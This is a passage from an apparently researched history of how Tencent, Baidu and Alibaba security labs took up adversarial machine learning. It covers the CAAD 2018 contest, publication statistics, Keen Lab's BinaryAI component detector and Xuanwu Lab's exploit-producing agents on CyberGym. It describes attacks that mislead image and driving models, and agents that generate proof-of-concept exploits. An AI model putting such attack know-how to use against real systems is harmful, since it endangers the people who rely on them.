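In 2018 GeekPwn, which Keen's founders had started, held the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). GeekPwn (2018) credits the contest to Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), a paper by contestants, the rules were nearly identical to those of Google Brain's contest the year before. Tencent and Alibaba were among the entrants. GeekPwn's announcement does not mention recruitment, so CAAD was a research contest at a hacking event rather than a Tencent hiring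 programme.

The online part began in May 2018 and attracted nearly 100 teams. They competed in three tasks: making an unknown classifier give any wrong label, making it give a chosen wrong label, and building a classifier that resisted such attacks. The overall winner, a team of three, came first in both attack tasks and third in defence. Its members were a data scientist, an intern at Borealis AI and a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and none of them worked for Tencent, Baidu or Alibaba.

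Six teams, or possibly a few more, also competed on stage in Shanghai that October (GeekPwn's list of participants is hard to count). The winners were Yuxin Wu of Facebook and Cihang Xie, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. They altered a picture of the event's host so that Amazon's celebrity recognition identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger. Two teams, Blade and USTC-ALIBABA, received special mentions.

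Blade was very probably Tencent's Blade Team, a lab known for finding bugs in TensorFlow's code. If so, its members were attacking and defending models within a year of finding those bugs, another case of hackers learning the new subject. The other team's name suggests that Alibaba entered jointly with the University of Science and Technology of China.

CAAD at least gave the companies a place to meet specialists. Yinpeng Dong was on a Tsinghua University team that reached the top three in all three online tasks, and in 2021 he helped organise Alibaba's white-box contest. So the companies kept meeting the same small group of academics, and could work with them without hiring them.

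CAAD's prizes totalled $100,000, less than half of the $215,000 that Keen had won at a single mobile contest in 2016. Prize money gave skilled hackers little reason to switch to machine learning, so the labs must have had other reasons for their interest in it.

### How far business explains the choice of subject

Baidu had the clearest business reason, because it was developing self-driving cars. X-Lab promised in its slides not to comment on commercial driving systems, but according to his biography, Jia was working on memory safety and the security of neural networks in an "autonomous vehicle platform", presumably Apollo. His job therefore covered both ordinary software flaws and attacks on models. The public work on YOLOv3 could help Baidu protect its own cars without discussing them.

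For Alibaba, the link to the marketplace is almost as direct, since sellers who alter photographs are a daily problem for its filters. The company gave a broader reason in the contest announcement, writing that AI security had become more important because AI now drove many practical applications, and that Alibaba Security wanted to be an "AI defender".

Tencent doesn't make cars, but its Keen lab had sought partnerships with car makers since 2015. Keen belonged to the group that sells Tencent's cloud and industry services, so a successful attack on a Tesla was good advertising. The South China Morning Post put Elon Musk's praise in a headline.

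Several projects fit this pattern badly. Alibaba's researchers used sound to disturb headsets, phones and a drone made by other companies. Baidu's X-Team found dozens of flaws in Google's TensorFlow, although Baidu has its own framework, PaddlePaddle. Two Baidu Research employees attacked Apollo and published the result, which could have embarrassed the company. Tencent held shares in Tesla when Keen showed a Tesla driving into the oncoming lane.

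Companies of this size have some commercial interest in nearly every subject, so a possible business reason is weak evidence of why a lab chose a project. Alibaba sells other firms' headsets, for example, Baidu's engineers may use TensorFlow, and a company that publishes flaws in its own product may look more trustworthy. Business explains well why Baidu studied cars and Alibaba studied product photographs, but not why a lab chose one product or attack over another. The researchers' own skills and curiosity probably mattered more in those choices.

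### How much the companies published

The Emerging Technology Observatory, which counts research articles by subject, puts Tencent and Alibaba close behind Microsoft in adversarial machine learning. Its figures cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from the company:

| Company | Articles | Average citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 140 | 83.5 |
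| Tencent | 128 | 71.1 |
| Alibaba | 125 | 59.4 |
| IBM | 120 | 70.8 |
| Baidu | 52 | 78.5 |

Baidu published far less than the other two Chinese companies, but its articles averaged slightly more citations. With only 52 articles, a single popular one can raise the average considerably, so this is weak evidence that Baidu's work was better.

The figures in this table cover whole companies, not just their security labs. An article from Tencent AI Lab counts as much as one from Keen, and a university paper counts for Alibaba if one author was an intern there. The security labs' best-known work may not be counted, because Keen released its 2019 Tesla study as a report of its own and X-Lab gave its talk on the printed patch in 2018, before the period began.

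The table is more useful as a measure of how many specialists the companies had. Tencent published 128 articles in six years, or about 21 a year, which is too many to be the work of a few hackers with a side interest. Keen and Blade Team therefore belonged to a company with plenty of expertise in the subject, even if the hackers had little themselves. Zhuque Lab drew on this expertise when it wrote its threat matrix with Tencent AI Lab.

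Most of the research took place at universities. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 545 articles and Tsinghua University 384. The three companies' 305 articles equal about 3% of the 8,984 with an author from a Chinese organisation. China's yearly output roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while that of the United States fell by 9%. Chinese labs hiring people with experience in adversarial machine learning therefore had far more candidates by 2024 than when Keen published its Tesla report.

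### How Keen began to use models for hacking work

By 2020, besides attacking neural networks, Keen was also training them to analyse software. The main result is BinaryAI, which recognises open-source components inside compiled software. Tencent Security Keen Lab's *BinaryAI* (2021) dates the release to 11 August 2021, the same month the lane paper appeared.

Companies often build products from free software that other people wrote. If one of those components has a known flaw, the product may have it too. The component would be easy to identify in the source code, but customers get only the compiled version, which usually lacks names and comments.

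Older tools look for text that survives compilation, such as error messages. Such text can mislead, as Jiang, An and colleagues (2024) explain in *BinaryAI*. The message "407 Proxy Authentication Required" occurs in more than 50 of the open-source projects they collected, so finding it in a program hardly narrows the search. Three of the seven authors worked at Keen and the others at a university in Shenzhen.

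BinaryAI instead compares functions, the small units that make up a program. It first uses Ghidra, a free tool from the NSA, to turn the compiled program back into something like source code. A language model then converts each function into a list of numbers. The team trained this model, a 410-million-parameter version of the public model Pythia, on about 10 million pairs, each matching a compiled function with its original source code. Training made the lists in each pair more similar and those of unrelated functions less similar. To identify an unknown function, BinaryAI looks for the source functions with the most similar lists.

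The model alone ranked the right original first for only about 227 of every 1,000 functions in the test. BinaryAI then uses the order of functions in the compiled program. Functions from the same source file usually end up next to each other, so if the neighbours of an uncertain function all come from one file, the right match is probably in that file too. This step raised the number of correct matches to 669. The maximum was about 705, because for the rest the right function was not among the model's 100 best suggestions.

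The largest improvement therefore came from knowing how compilers and linkers arrange code, the kind of knowledge a reverse engineer has. Jiang and colleagues also report that their model found about twice as many correct matches as CodeCMR, the best earlier model. Tencent Security Keen Lab's *BinaryAI Python SDK* lists CodeCMR among the team's previous papers, so the comparison shows the lab improving on its own work more than outperforming competitors.

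A comparison with other tools is more informative for customers. Suppose a program contains 20 open-source components. At the rates Jiang and colleagues measured, the tools would give these results:

| Tool | Components found | Components wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryAI | 13 | 2 |
| A well-known commercial product | 12 | 4 |
| B2SFinder, an academic tool | 11 | 24 |

BinaryAI's main advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. It still misses about a third of the components, so a program with a clean result may still contain old code.

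BinaryAI is unlikely to have prevented Keen's 2016 Tesla break-in, which exploited old flaws, because Tesla surely knew that its car ran Linux and WebKit. The tool is more useful to a manufacturer that buys finished software from a supplier and can't see what is in it.

Keen's founding statement had promised that its research would go into Tencent products, and BinaryAI is an example. The lab describes it as a platform built on experience in AI security and static analysis (examining a program without running it). Outside users need an access key and must sign their requests by the same method as Tencent Cloud's customers.

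### The labs after 2021

Qiyi Tang, Sen Nie and Shi Wu, who co-wrote the lane paper, kept working on this subject. They also co-wrote *Are We There Yet?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), a study of component detection, with researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Northeastern University in China. In July 2025 all three still listed Keen as their employer in a paper on using a language model to compare compiled programs (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025). That paper's first author worked at ShanghaiTech University.

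Nie had moved from breaking into cars to misleading their neural networks and then to analysing software with models, all at one lab. Keen seems to have usually added academic knowledge through joint papers. Du, who had worked on both break-ins and on the lane attack, is not an author of *BinaryAI*, but that doesn't mean he had left. These papers also don't show that Keen had stopped testing cars, since a lab that works for car makers may not publish everything it finds.

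At Baidu, Zhong moved closer to conventional hacking. Three years after the printed patch, he contributed to AIModel-Mutator, which searches for flaws in TensorFlow's code. The talk on the tool listed his employer as Baidu Security and didn't mention X-Lab. Baidu may have reorganised the team, or the speakers may have used the name of the larger department. The last major attacks on driving models under X-Lab's name date from 2018 and 2019, and they don't show what Baidu tests privately in 2026.

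Alibaba's AAIG released the code for its 2022 attack on image classifiers and a library for defending them, but neither shows what its researchers do now. The current work of Tencent's younger Zhuque Lab is easier to trace because the lab is still updating its scanner for AI agents.

Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, a separate team that once competed at Pwn2Own alongside Keen, now uses AI agents to look for software flaws. Its system, Atuin AI, assigns the work to several agents, which read source code or compiled programs and try to produce a working attack as proof. In *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), the lab reports that Atuin AI solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84%) on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws.

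Atuin AI runs on GLM-5.1, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model with Claude Code, a general programming agent, which would be about 230 fewer tasks than Atuin AI. Xuanwu Lab attributes the difference to Atuin AI's design, security skills and control of the workflow. That is plausible, but the lab tested its own system, and more computing time per task could also have raised the score.

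Agents of this kind do some of the work that Keen's members used to do by hand. Chen Liang, for example, had spent two months reading code before he found a usable flaw for Pwn2Own. CyberGym tests a slightly different skill, because the agent only has to show how to trigger a flaw that is already known.
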